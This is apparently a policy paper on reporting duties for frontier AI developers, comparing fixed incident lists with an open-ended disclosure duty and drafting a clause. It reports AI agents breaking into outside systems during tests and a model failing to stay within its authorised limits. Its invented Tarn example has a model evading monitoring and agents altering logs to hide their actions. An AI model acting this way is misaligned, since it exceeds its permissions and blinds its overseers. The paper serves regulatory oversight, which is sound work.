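| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | A small team; Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | By agreement with developers | Agreements, a federal law against officials disclosing trade secrets, and a freedom of information exemption |
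| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and seek fines | More than 125, not all working on the most capable models | Can require access to evaluate a model, but the AI Act mostly applies once a model is on the market | Duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the AI Act |
| Embedded outside evaluators | None | Depends on agreements with each company | As much as the company allows | Depends on agreements with each company |

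The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work, and its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that covered testing before and after release. Staff at both could understand a technical disclosure, but neither body could require a company to make one or answer follow-up questions.

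The main obstacle in Britain may be the type of staff rather than the number. The PRA has about one employee per firm, while the institute has more than 100 technical staff and only a handful of leading developers to follow. But most of the institute's staff are researchers and engineers who study models. Supervising a developer would also mean following how the company organises its research, who makes decisions and whether it has kept its promises.

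The AI Office has much stronger powers. Under Article 91, it may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before formally demanding information, the closest the AI Act comes to the conversations between UK supervisors and banks. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model, including through access to its source code, if the information it has received is not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this, much as the PRA uses skilled persons. But the structured dialogue is a step towards a demand for information, so it does not give a developer a regular occasion to mention something nobody has asked about.

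Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could be the first outsiders to notice a change in how a company does its research. They resemble the New York Fed's examiners, but examiners work for the state and a bank cannot send them away. A company may be able to withdraw its invitation to evaluators, which gives them an additional reason to defer to it. The closest precedent is METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Evaluators also need the company's permission, or a law that allows it, to pass confidential findings to a government.

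New York's new office for AI developers may become the closest American equivalent of a supervisor, because its parent department has long examined banks and handled their confidential information. Its first task, though, will be handling the reports listed in the RAISE Act.

For now, a developer could voluntarily tell any of the three existing public bodies about an unforeseen change in its research. The UK institute is probably the best at understanding an unreleased model. The AI Office is the only one that could follow up with a legal demand, and its power is clearest when the change affects a model already on the European market.

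## Comparing an open-ended duty with a fixed list on real AI events

Even if government officials understood AI developers, they would have to decide what developers must tell them. Legal scholars have long compared detailed requirements with general ones, and events at AI companies in 2026 allow a rough test of both.

### When detailed rules pay

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, defines a "rule" as a law whose requirements officials settle before people act, and a "standard" as one whose requirements a court or regulator settles afterwards. A fixed list of reportable events is a rule in this sense. An open-ended duty such as the FCA's Principle 11 is a standard, even though the FCA's Handbook labels it a rule.

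Rules take more work to write than standards because officials must work out the right answer in advance, but they take less work to apply because companies and regulators don't each have to work it out again. Detailed rules are therefore more efficient for frequent, similar events, and standards for rare, varied ones.

Suppose that researching and writing a new trigger costs £600,000, and that deciding whether an event meets it costs £2,000 each time. Under an open-ended duty, the same decision costs £14,000 in lawyers' and supervisors' time. With these invented figures, the trigger pays for itself after

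£600,000 ÷ (£14,000 − £2,000) = 50 events

If five developers each face the event once, the open-ended duty costs £70,000 in total and the trigger costs £610,000.

This calculation assumes that officials can describe the event in advance. If they can't, a list is easy to apply but misses the event. The weakness of a standard is that the company can interpret vague words in its own favour, and it knows more about its own conduct than the regulator does.

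Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. California's trigger for deception by a model shows why the two are separate. The trigger is detailed and sets several conditions, but one of them, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is a matter of judgement. Developers therefore face much of the uncertainty of a standard, while the state still misses any event that fails one of the other conditions.

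The number of similar events can also change quickly. Until July 2026, no developer's unreleased models were publicly known to have attacked an outside organisation on their own. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving agents that acted in unintended ways, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. On Kaplow's reasoning, such break-ins have become common enough to justify their own trigger.

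### What principles need in order to work

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, studied regulation by general principles when the FSA was its best-known advocate. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes seven paradoxes. The most important is that principles can help a regulator and its firms trust each other, but work well only where some trust already exists. Enforcement raises a similar difficulty, because firms will ignore principles that nobody enforces, but heavy punishment makes them demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

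Both paradoxes would be worse for a new AI authority than for the FCA. The new authority would start with no history of dealing with developers and no published decisions, and its first big fine might convince developers that the duty was a trap.

*The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) traces how the approach lost favour among financial regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. Principle 11 survived that change, probably in part because supervisors also received regular returns and notifications of listed events, against which they could judge a firm's silence.

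In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) applied the choice between principles and rules to advanced AI before any of the American state laws existed. They asked how specific requirements should be, and who should specify them, for nine safety practices, including reporting information about models. They recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision while regulators gained expertise, then moving towards detailed rules as safety practices matured. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast.

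American legislators took only part of this approach. Their laws let developers write their own safety frameworks, which is close to regulation by principle, but nobody supervises the developers closely. For incident reporting, the states began with specific triggers, although they had very few incidents to base them on.

### Proposals for reporting on AI research

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to learn how far AI companies are automating their own research. Most are lists. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out 14 metrics and suggested four of them for confidential reporting to governments:

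- how far AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging experiments
- how the company divides its computing power among research activities
- computing's share of research spending

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on computing and $2 billion on research staff, so computing is 75% of the total. If it doubles its spending on computing and keeps the same staff, that share rises to 86%. AI systems may have taken over some of the staff's work, or the company may only have trained a larger model. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and recommend reading several together.

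*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposed 15 questions about the models a developer uses internally. They include how long the models generally work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The timing of reports is more open, since developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues thought a fixed schedule would be easier to enforce and reports prompted by change would be more informative, but they left others to define a "significant change".

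Their main suggestion for that definition is that a developer should update its report whenever something invalidates its published argument that its models are safe. This resembles the European Code's rule on updating safety reports. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to report new uses of AI in sensitive research work, even if the safety argument still held. They say their questions are not exhaustive, but acknowledge that developers may treat any proposed standard as the most they need to do.

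*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a runaway acceleration in which AI systems keep improving AI systems. It finds that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what to measure. It proposes standard indicators, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and reports on how companies oversee those systems and on incidents involving them.

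The proposal closest to an open-ended duty came from the Institute for Law & AI. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued that reporting should depend on which information, such as unexpected information, is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. But they also wanted regulators to write and revise the detailed requirements, so in practice developers might still work from a list, though officials could update it without new legislation.

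Principle 11 makes the firm solely responsible for deciding what to report, and none of these proposals does the same for AI developers. The metrics would be better than an open-ended duty at tracking the speed of changes that researchers already expect, but much worse at revealing a change in how AI research works that no metric was designed to capture.

### Three breaches by AI agents

Suppose that in 2026 every large AI developer had owed an open-ended duty, worded like Principle 11, to an authority whose staff understood AI. As with a bank, a rule of thumb for disclosure is whether the news would change what a supervisor watches, asks or does. No regulator has applied such a duty to AI developers, so the answers are judgements made easier by hindsight.

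On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age article, uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past tests and training runs. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

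None of the current triggers required OpenAI to report this incident. Nobody was hurt, and an agent that breaks into someone else's system isn't necessarily deceiving its own developer. European law mostly applies to models on the market. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian government called the impact "relatively minor" and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

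An open-ended duty would have applied by 12 August at the latest. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company a month earlier, so an authority would have wanted to know that they had also entered a government system. If Australian officials had received the news on 12 August and taken the same five days to act, the portal would have gone offline 29 days sooner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). The PRA had drawn the same lesson from Standard Chartered's four-month investigation. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

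A duty to disclose would not have fixed two parts of the delay on its own. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach until its review, and a company cannot report what it has not noticed. If OpenAI had owed the duty to an American authority, Australia would have learned of the breach only if that authority passed on the news.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, took place between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced it the next day. The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's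 cyber office had replied by 23 July.

Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against the incident definition that the three state laws share. Three of its four categories require kinds of harm that did not occur. On the fourth, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but found it hard to show that an attack with limited financial damage had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack.

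California officials took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

An open-ended duty would clearly have covered the attack by 20 July, but the government would then have learned of it only a day before the public. Earlier warning signs mattered more. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI also found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An authority told of these signs in June could have asked OpenAI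 to restrict its riskiest tests until it understood them.

The duty may or may not have covered those signs. METR had already reported that models often cheated on its hardest tests, so OpenAI's staff might reasonably have seen odd behaviour as a familiar nuisance. But the FCA's guidance treats a significant failure of controls as reportable even when nobody has lost anything. If OpenAI knew in May that its controls were failing, it should have reported that. The outside investigators could not settle the question, because OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

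Anthropic's breaches also raise the question of what the company knew. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover these incidents either.

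It is unclear when Anthropic realised that the breaches had happened. If its staff knew in the spring, an open-ended duty would have required a report then, and the authority could have warned other developers to check their tests before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic discovered the breaches only by looking back in July, the duty would have achieved almost nothing. Meta has disclosed incidents of the same kind, so an authority that received reports from all three companies might have recognised a shared problem that each company thought was its own mistake.

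### Three changes without a breach

Anthropic did not report until September that the share of its research led by Claude had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. An open-ended duty would probably have required earlier notice, but the change was gradual, so it is hard to say when notice would have been due.

Suppose a supervisor would have wanted to know when the share passed 10%. If it started at 1%, it passed 10% in late April if it rose by equal amounts each month, or in late June if it grew by the same percentage each month. Notice would then have come about three to five months before publication. Anthropic may not have had the index by then, but its researchers could have described the change without a number. The authority could then have asked other developers for similar information, and an outside study like METR's could have started earlier.

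Anthropic could reasonably have argued that no notice was due, because it had already written publicly about AI speeding up its research and a regulator doesn't need notice of what it already knows. But the authority would not have learned from those general statements that Claude's role had grown so quickly.

OpenAI's pause in work on Astra, then an unreleased model, is the only one of the six cases that would probably have led to a report under current law. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, Fortune (2026) reported. If OpenAI had assessed the risk of using Astra internally, its next summary to California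 should have covered the assessment, up to three months later. An open-ended duty would have required notice as soon as OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the critical level, and the authority could then have examined the new controls before work resumed.

A trigger based on the company's own classification can fail if the company delays classifying. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts told Fortune that the unreleased model involved seemed to have already met OpenAI's "critical" threshold. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. Under an open-ended duty, OpenAI would have had to consider whether an authority would want to know about the model's abilities, even if it had not yet decided which level they met.

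In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The main disclosure rules in America and Europe apply when a company releases a model, so OpenAI did not have to make the reports that a release would have required.

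An open-ended duty would probably have covered the test results, because the model still existed and the authority would want to know whether OpenAI's staff were using it. The authority would not want to hear about every abandoned model, since developers abandon many for ordinary reasons. This one was significant because the company had planned to release it within weeks and because the problem concerned control of the model.

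The table compares the cases. New York's and Illinois's triggers were not yet in force, but they would have given the same results as California's. The entries in the last three columns are judgements, except that California officials have said the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable.

| Event | What the developer knew, and when | Current legal triggers | Open-ended duty | What earlier notice could have allowed |
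|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Recorded by 12 August; told Australia on 10 September | None | Yes, by 12 August | Taking the portal offline about four weeks sooner |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Irregular activity in May; linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Probably none | Yes, by 20 July; uncertain for the earlier signs | Restricting risky tests before the attack, if the duty covered the earlier signs |
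| Anthropic's three breaches | Date of discovery unclear; public on 30 July | None | Yes, on discovery | Warning other developers, perhaps before the Hugging Face attack |
| Rise in research led by Claude | Gradual change from February to August; published in September | None | Probably, from spring or early summer | Questions to other developers and an earlier outside study |
| Paused internal work on Astra | Possible critical hacking ability, announced on 7 August | Next quarterly summary, if OpenAI had assessed internal use | Yes, at once | Examining the new controls before work resumed |
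| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Failed tests before the press report of late September | None, unless OpenAI had assessed internal use | Probably, when the results were clear | Asking whether staff were still using the model |

### The case for a list

These results make the open-ended duty look better than it is, because they compare it with the lists that legislators actually wrote. A better list could have covered several of the same events.

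AI developers foresaw automated AI research. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said in 2025 that one was a few years away. The European Code already names the ability to automate AI research as something developers should consider. California's legislators could have required figures on automated AI research when they passed SB 53 in 2025, so the omission doesn't show that lists can't deal with the subject.

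They could also have written broader incident triggers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Wiener is not neutral, because he is running for Congress partly on his record on AI. But if he is right, the gap in California's law came from political compromise rather than a lack of foresight. The opponents of SB 1047 would also have opposed an open-ended duty.

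Legislators can also amend a list after an event exposes a gap. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A reporting trigger with the same wording would probably cover all three breaches, but none of the other three events. The amendment would still be worthwhile because break-ins have turned out to be common, but it would come after the first serious case.

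Lists also produce data that officials can compare. Anthropic chose its own measure of how much research Claude leads, and another developer could define "leads" differently. If every developer had to report the same figure each quarter, calculated the same way, officials would have seen the rise at Anthropic by the summer without anyone having to decide whether it was worth mentioning, and could have seen whether it was happening elsewhere. An open-ended duty might produce a detailed letter from one company and nothing from another, and officials would not know whether the second had less to report or had judged the matter differently.

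But a fixed measure can lose its value. Chan and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored at the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. A law that required scores on those tests would have kept producing reports after the scores stopped being informative.

A fixed list also gives firms more certainty about when they must report. Prudential argued that a firm could not tell when its duty to report began, and AI developers could make that argument more strongly because they have no earlier decisions on AI to guide them. A fixed deadline would also have left OpenAI little room to wait for more facts about the Medicare breach. OpenAI took about 20 business days to tell Australia. By September it was reportedly promising to disclose incidents publicly within six business days, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

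But how much certainty a list provides depends on its wording. Arnold and Llerena spent several paragraphs on whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable, and concluded only that it arguably was not. A trigger such as "a model gained unauthorised access to a system outside the company" would have been much clearer.

The most serious argument for lists is that they are harder for a reluctant developer to evade. The six events are little evidence of how such a developer would behave, because all of them became public, mostly because companies disclosed them voluntarily. Under an open-ended duty, a reluctant developer could read "reasonably expect" narrowly and hope that nobody found out. If it thought the chance of discovery was one in ten, a maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, would cost it $100,000 on average. Officials would notice a missing quarterly return almost every time,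 so the same maximum fine would cost it close to $1 million a quarter.

This advantage comes from regular returns, not from lists of incidents. When a developer reports no incident, officials can't tell whether nothing happened or it kept quiet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The quarterly summaries of internal use have the same problem, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send.

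A reluctant developer could still file false figures, and officials might take months to notice, as the PRA did with Standard Chartered's mistaken ones. But once they noticed, they would have to prove only that a specific statement was false. To punish silence under an open-ended duty, they would have to prove what the developer knew and what a reasonable authority would have expected to hear, and a new authority might not yet have said what it expected.

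## Drafting an open-ended duty for AI developers

A law can combine a fixed list of reportable events with an open-ended duty, as UK financial rules do. British energy and gambling rules do the same, and their wording is a useful starting point for a clause on AI developers.

### Open-ended duties in energy and gambling

Ofgem regulates gas and electricity companies in Great Britain. When it proposed stricter supplier licences, Ofgem (2020) said that some suppliers were uncooperative and not transparent, which delayed the discovery of problems and put customers at risk. It looked at the FCA's rules, among others, and proposed requiring suppliers to be open and cooperative. By 2022 the gas supply licence contained this requirement as Condition 5A (Ofgem 2022, contents).

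Some suppliers objected, much as Prudential had, that the wording was too broad and open to interpretation. One wanted to limit the duty to matters the regulator needed for its statutory functions. Another wanted it to apply only when a supplier was in financial difficulty or at material risk of breaking the rules. Ofgem kept the scope broad and left suppliers to judge what to report, but gave examples, such as changing billing software or moving a call centre in-house. It also confirmed that suppliers could still challenge its decisions.

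The UK government's *Standard conditions load control licence* contains wording that a legislature could almost copy. Load controllers are companies that remotely adjust how much electricity their customers' appliances use. The licence requires them to disclose "any circumstance relating to the licensee of which the Authority would reasonably expect notice" to perform its statutory functions, and to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours.

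Under its *LCCP Information requirements*, the Gambling Commission expects operators to report anything it would reasonably need to know. It gives examples, such as an auditor's report of serious management failings, and lists what an operator's report should contain. Operators do not have to report a matter again if they have already reported it under the fixed list.

These rules show that British officials outside finance think the wording is usable, but not that regulators learn more as a result. Energy and gambling companies also need a licence and could lose it, whereas an AI developer can operate without one.

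### Who reports, and to whom

The draft clause below assumes that the law names a single authority, the Office.

> A covered developer must disclose to the Office anything relating to its AI work of which the Office would reasonably expect notice in order to perform its functions. Those functions include tracking how quickly AI is advancing and how developers use AI in their own research.

California counts a developer as large only if it meets a computing threshold and has revenue above $500 million. That would leave out a well-funded company that sells nothing and does all its work internally. The duty should therefore cover any developer that meets the computing threshold and has either revenue or annual AI research spending above $500 million.

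UK banks may have to report the same news to two regulators. Reporting to one is simpler, and a national regulator would spare developers from following several states' expectations. But a state could act sooner than Congress. Either way, the law should require the regulator to warn other governments that face a specific danger, such as Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

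The Gambling Commission's code requires operators to report matters that "in their view" could have a material impact. This test is easier for a company to apply, but an overconfident company could leave out a material problem without breaching it. The draft therefore covers what the Office would reasonably expect to be told.

The phrase "in order to perform its functions" stops officials from expecting information merely because they are curious. Paragraph 2 gives the Office functions beyond handling incidents, because otherwise it could hardly expect to hear about automated AI research.

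### What to report, and how sure to be

> 3. AI work includes training, internal deployment, security, the use of AI in research, the results of safety tests, and anything else that could significantly affect these.
> 4. The duty applies when the developer has information, or would have it after reasonable enquiry, suggesting that a matter has arisen, may have arisen or may arise in the foreseeable future. The developer must consider how likely the matter is and how serious it would be.

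A legislature could limit the duty to the five named subjects, which would make it more predictable. But a developer in financial trouble might have to sell its models or dismiss its security staff, and neither is on the list. Principle 11 covers "anything relating to the firm", which is too wide for a technology group that also sells phones or advertising. Paragraph 3 is broader than the list but narrower than Principle 11.

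Requiring certainty before disclosure would let a developer investigate for months, as Standard Chartered did. The draft instead uses the FCA's lower standard, which can be uncomfortable for firms. According to Allen & Overy's *FCA Principle 11*, firms must tell the FCA if they "may" have significantly infringed competition law, though the FCA expects them to be sensible about it.

### When to report

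> 5. The developer must give notice as soon as practicable, and no later than five working days after a manager of the work concerned has the information. The limit is 24 hours if the developer has stopped work for safety reasons or if serious harm may be imminent.
> 6. The first notice may be oral and need only contain the facts the developer knows at the time. The developer must correct it if it proves wrong.

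Load controllers must disclose a circumstance as soon as it arises or they become aware of it, which leaves room for argument about when they became aware. A fixed time limit makes that argument easier to settle. The limit runs from when a research manager becomes aware, not the legal department, so slow internal communication can't extend it.

Gradual changes need another rule, which guidance can supply. A developer should compare its present position with what it last told the Office. Otherwise, it could treat each month's change as too small to report.

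### Group companies and the responsible executive

> 7. The developer must take into account the AI work of other companies in its group and of its contractors.
> 8. The developer must name an executive who is responsible for these notices and may give them without anyone's approval.

The FCA binds the regulated firm and makes it consider what other companies in its corporate group do. Under the FCA's *PRIN 1.1 Application and purpose*, poor controls at a sister company do not automatically put the firm in breach; the test is how they could affect the firm. The same approach would stop an AI developer from avoiding the duty by moving its automated research into a subsidiary. A law could instead bind every company in the group, but many would have nothing to report.

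Paragraph 8 lets the executive report even if the chief executive objects. The law could go further and impose a personal duty to disclose. Gambling rules appear to do this, since the Gambling Commission expects individual licence holders to disclose anything it would reasonably expect to know. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would limit such a duty, so the draft fines only the company.

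### Privilege, secrecy and penalties

> 9. The developer need not hand over legally privileged communications, but must disclose the facts.
> 10. The Office must keep notices secret. It may share them only with public bodies that need them to prevent harm and are also required to keep them secret.
> 11. The maximum penalty is 3% of worldwide revenue for withholding a matter knowingly or recklessly, and $1 million for withholding one carelessly. There is no penalty for a reasonable decision that the developer recorded at the time.

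The load control licence instead excuses a company from disclosing anything it could not be made to produce as evidence in a civil case. This exemption is neat, but it may also protect facts that would incriminate the company.

Paragraph 10 gives no power to publish trade secrets in the public interest. The Office could publish anonymised yearly summaries, but these would need care because, with only a few developers, readers might work out which one a summary describes.

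The higher penalty has to outweigh the benefit of silence. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion would save $20 million by hiding a problem, and thinks the chance of being caught is 10%. California's $1 million cap would hardly deter it. A cap of 3% of revenue would allow a fine of $300 million, and a 10% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $30 million, more than the developer would save by staying silent. The lower cap for careless developers reduces the pressure to report everything.

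### Combining the clause with a fixed list

> 12. A developer that has reported a matter under the fixed list need not report it again under paragraph 1.
> 13. Conduct that current guidance expressly permits is not a breach. Conduct is not permitted merely because the guidance does not cover the subject.

The list would keep the existing incident triggers and add one for a model that gains unauthorised access to an outside system. It would also require a quarterly return with a few standard figures, including the share of research tasks that AI systems lead. The open-ended duty would cover whatever the list missed, as well as important changes between returns.

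The Office would then publish examples of matters to report under paragraph 1:

- the share of research tasks that AI leads has risen by 10 percentage points since the developer last told the Office
- a model that staff are using does significantly worse on a safety test
- the developer halts a training run, test or internal use for safety reasons
- people stop reviewing a kind of research decision that they used to review

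The Office should also publish examples of what not to report, such as an experiment abandoned because it was too expensive. Paragraph 13 protects developers that rely on these examples. The Office should state whether each one sets a minimum standard or is only an illustration, to avoid a dispute like the one between Prudential and the FSA. Each example should expire after a year unless the Office renews it, because an example written for today's models could soon excuse a developer for not reporting something serious.

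### A worked example

Tarn, an invented developer, reports in its January 2027 quarterly return that AI systems lead 5% of its research tasks. The share then grows by the same proportion each month, to 9% at the end of January, 17% at the end of February and 30% at the end of March. The next return is due on 15 April.

In February, Tarn repeats a test of how often its main internal model tries to evade monitoring. The model does so in 21 of 1,000 runs, up from 6 of 1,000 in December. In March, AI agents managing a training run change its logging settings without permission, so that some of their actions go unrecorded. Engineers halt the run, which has already cost $90 million.

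| What Tarn knows, and when | Fixed list | Open-ended duty | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February: worse result on the monitoring test | No report, because the test was designed to provoke the behaviour | Call by 23 February, then a one-page note | Both results, possible causes, which teams use the model, any new restrictions |
| 3 March: AI led 17% of tasks in February | Quarterly return by 15 April | Written notice by 10 March | Monthly figures, how Tarn calculates them, which tasks changed, how much people still review |
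| 18 March: agents altered the logs and engineers halted the run | A report only if Tarn decides that the agents deceived it and materially increased catastrophic risk | Call by 19 March, then a written account | What the agents changed, what went unrecorded, whether the same agents work elsewhere |

Tarn does not need to report the rise to 9%, because it is only four percentage points. It would not need to report a test result of 8 in 1,000 either, because chance could easily explain a rise from 6 to 8. Chance would rarely produce a rise from 6 to 21.

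Tarn's engineers suspect that a change to the test caused the worse result, and want three weeks to check. Tarn should call by 23 February, before the check is finished, and mention the suspicion. If a rerun took only two days, Tarn could finish it before calling.

The notices need not contain model weights, code or the details of a training method. Officials who need technical records can read them at Tarn's offices. On 10 March the Office might ask for the research figure every month. Tarn would then not have to judge when the next rise is large enough to report.

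If Tarn had halted the run because the cooling system failed, it would not have had to report the halt.

Each event has a fairly innocent explanation, but together they are more worrying. AI systems are taking over research at Tarn while the main internal model is evading monitoring more often. With the fixed list alone, the Office might first hear from Tarn on 15 April, when it would receive a single figure, 30%. With the clause, it hears about the test 51 days earlier and can ask on 19 March whether the same model was managing the halted run.

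### Few precedents and fear of leaks

AI developers have no settled practice that shows what an authority expects. The published examples help, and monthly meetings and a first year without penalties for carelessness would also help. Even so, developers would at first make different decisions about similar events, and some would report too much.

The small number of developers would also mean few enforcement decisions to learn from. The Office could not simply publish anonymous versions of real cases, because readers would guess which company was involved. It could instead publish invented cases like Tarn's, with its own answers, and paragraph 13 would let developers rely on those. Invented cases are a weaker guide than real ones, because officials choose them and no court reviews the answers, though UK finance has few court rulings either.

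Developers' fear of leaks to rivals is harder to answer. Secrecy laws did not reassure Prudential's directors. A 2018 Oregon law makes drug manufacturers explain large price rises to a state agency, and by December 2023 they had claimed trade secret protection more than 10,500 times. The agency had not published any of that information by August 2025, according to Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. That is reassuring about deliberate publication but not about hackers or careless staff. The Office should therefore collect as little technical detail as possible, and bar its staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave.

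### The incentive not to measure

A developer cannot report a result it does not have, so a duty to report bad results gives it a reason not to look for them. Suppose a safety test costs $50,000 to run and helps the developer make better decisions worth $200,000. There is a 30% chance that the result will be reportable, and answering the Office's questions would then cost $1 million in staff time and delay. The expected cost is

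$50,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $350,000

and the developer skips the test. If answering questions cost only $200,000, the expected cost would be $110,000 and the developer would run it. Short first notices and restrained questioning therefore make developers more willing to measure.

Lower costs won't be enough to get developers to run the tests they most dislike, so the fixed list should require some measurements whatever their results. Paragraph 4 covers what a developer would have learned after reasonable enquiry, which makes deliberate ignorance risky. The Office could also publish an example of a developer that stops a regular test. That might make developers slower to start new tests, so the example should exempt trials of a few months.

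Developers are less likely to stop collecting figures on automated research than to stop producing safety results, because they spend heavily on computing and want to know whether AI is speeding up their work. But no rule can make a company investigate a danger that neither it nor the Office has thought of.

### American constitutional limits

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

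- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. Most laws survive it.

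The best precedent for a duty to report confidentially to a regulator is *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brown, 2011). A hedge fund refused to give the SEC a list of its holdings, arguing that the rule compelled speech and took its property without compensation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected both arguments as they applied to disclosure to the SEC alone. It compared the report to a tax return and reasoned that a trade secret keeps its value if the recipient must protect it. It found the fund's challenge to publication premature, because the SEC might still have kept the information confidential.

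Paragraph 10 is designed to benefit from that ruling, but that may not be enough. The SEC had specified exactly which facts it wanted, whereas the draft makes a developer decide what matters. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision about pregnancy centres, companies have also found it easier to argue that a required disclosure is too controversial for the lenient test. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, later blocked a law that made online businesses report on risks to children, partly because the law required them to "opine" on those risks. That objection may still apply when only officials read a company's opinion.

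The Ninth Circuit was more favourable to the Oregon drug law, upholding its reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny in a majority opinion by Judge Koh. The dissenting judge would have struck down the requirement to explain price rises but kept the duty to report several factual items, such as prices and sales revenue. Even the majority's reasoning fits AI research badly. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned drugs on sale, and an unreleased model is not on sale. A government defending the draft would do better to rely on confidentiality.

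The Supreme Court may change the rules. The drug manufacturers asked it to review the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on 22 June 2026 it invited the federal government's views, as it does for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The petition was still pending in early September, according to Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

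Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, supports the manufacturers. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that strict scrutiny should apply and that the First Amendment protects xAI's right to stay silent about how it trains its models. If the Court fully agreed, many AI reporting laws would be at risk, though the Court could leave confidential reports for another case.

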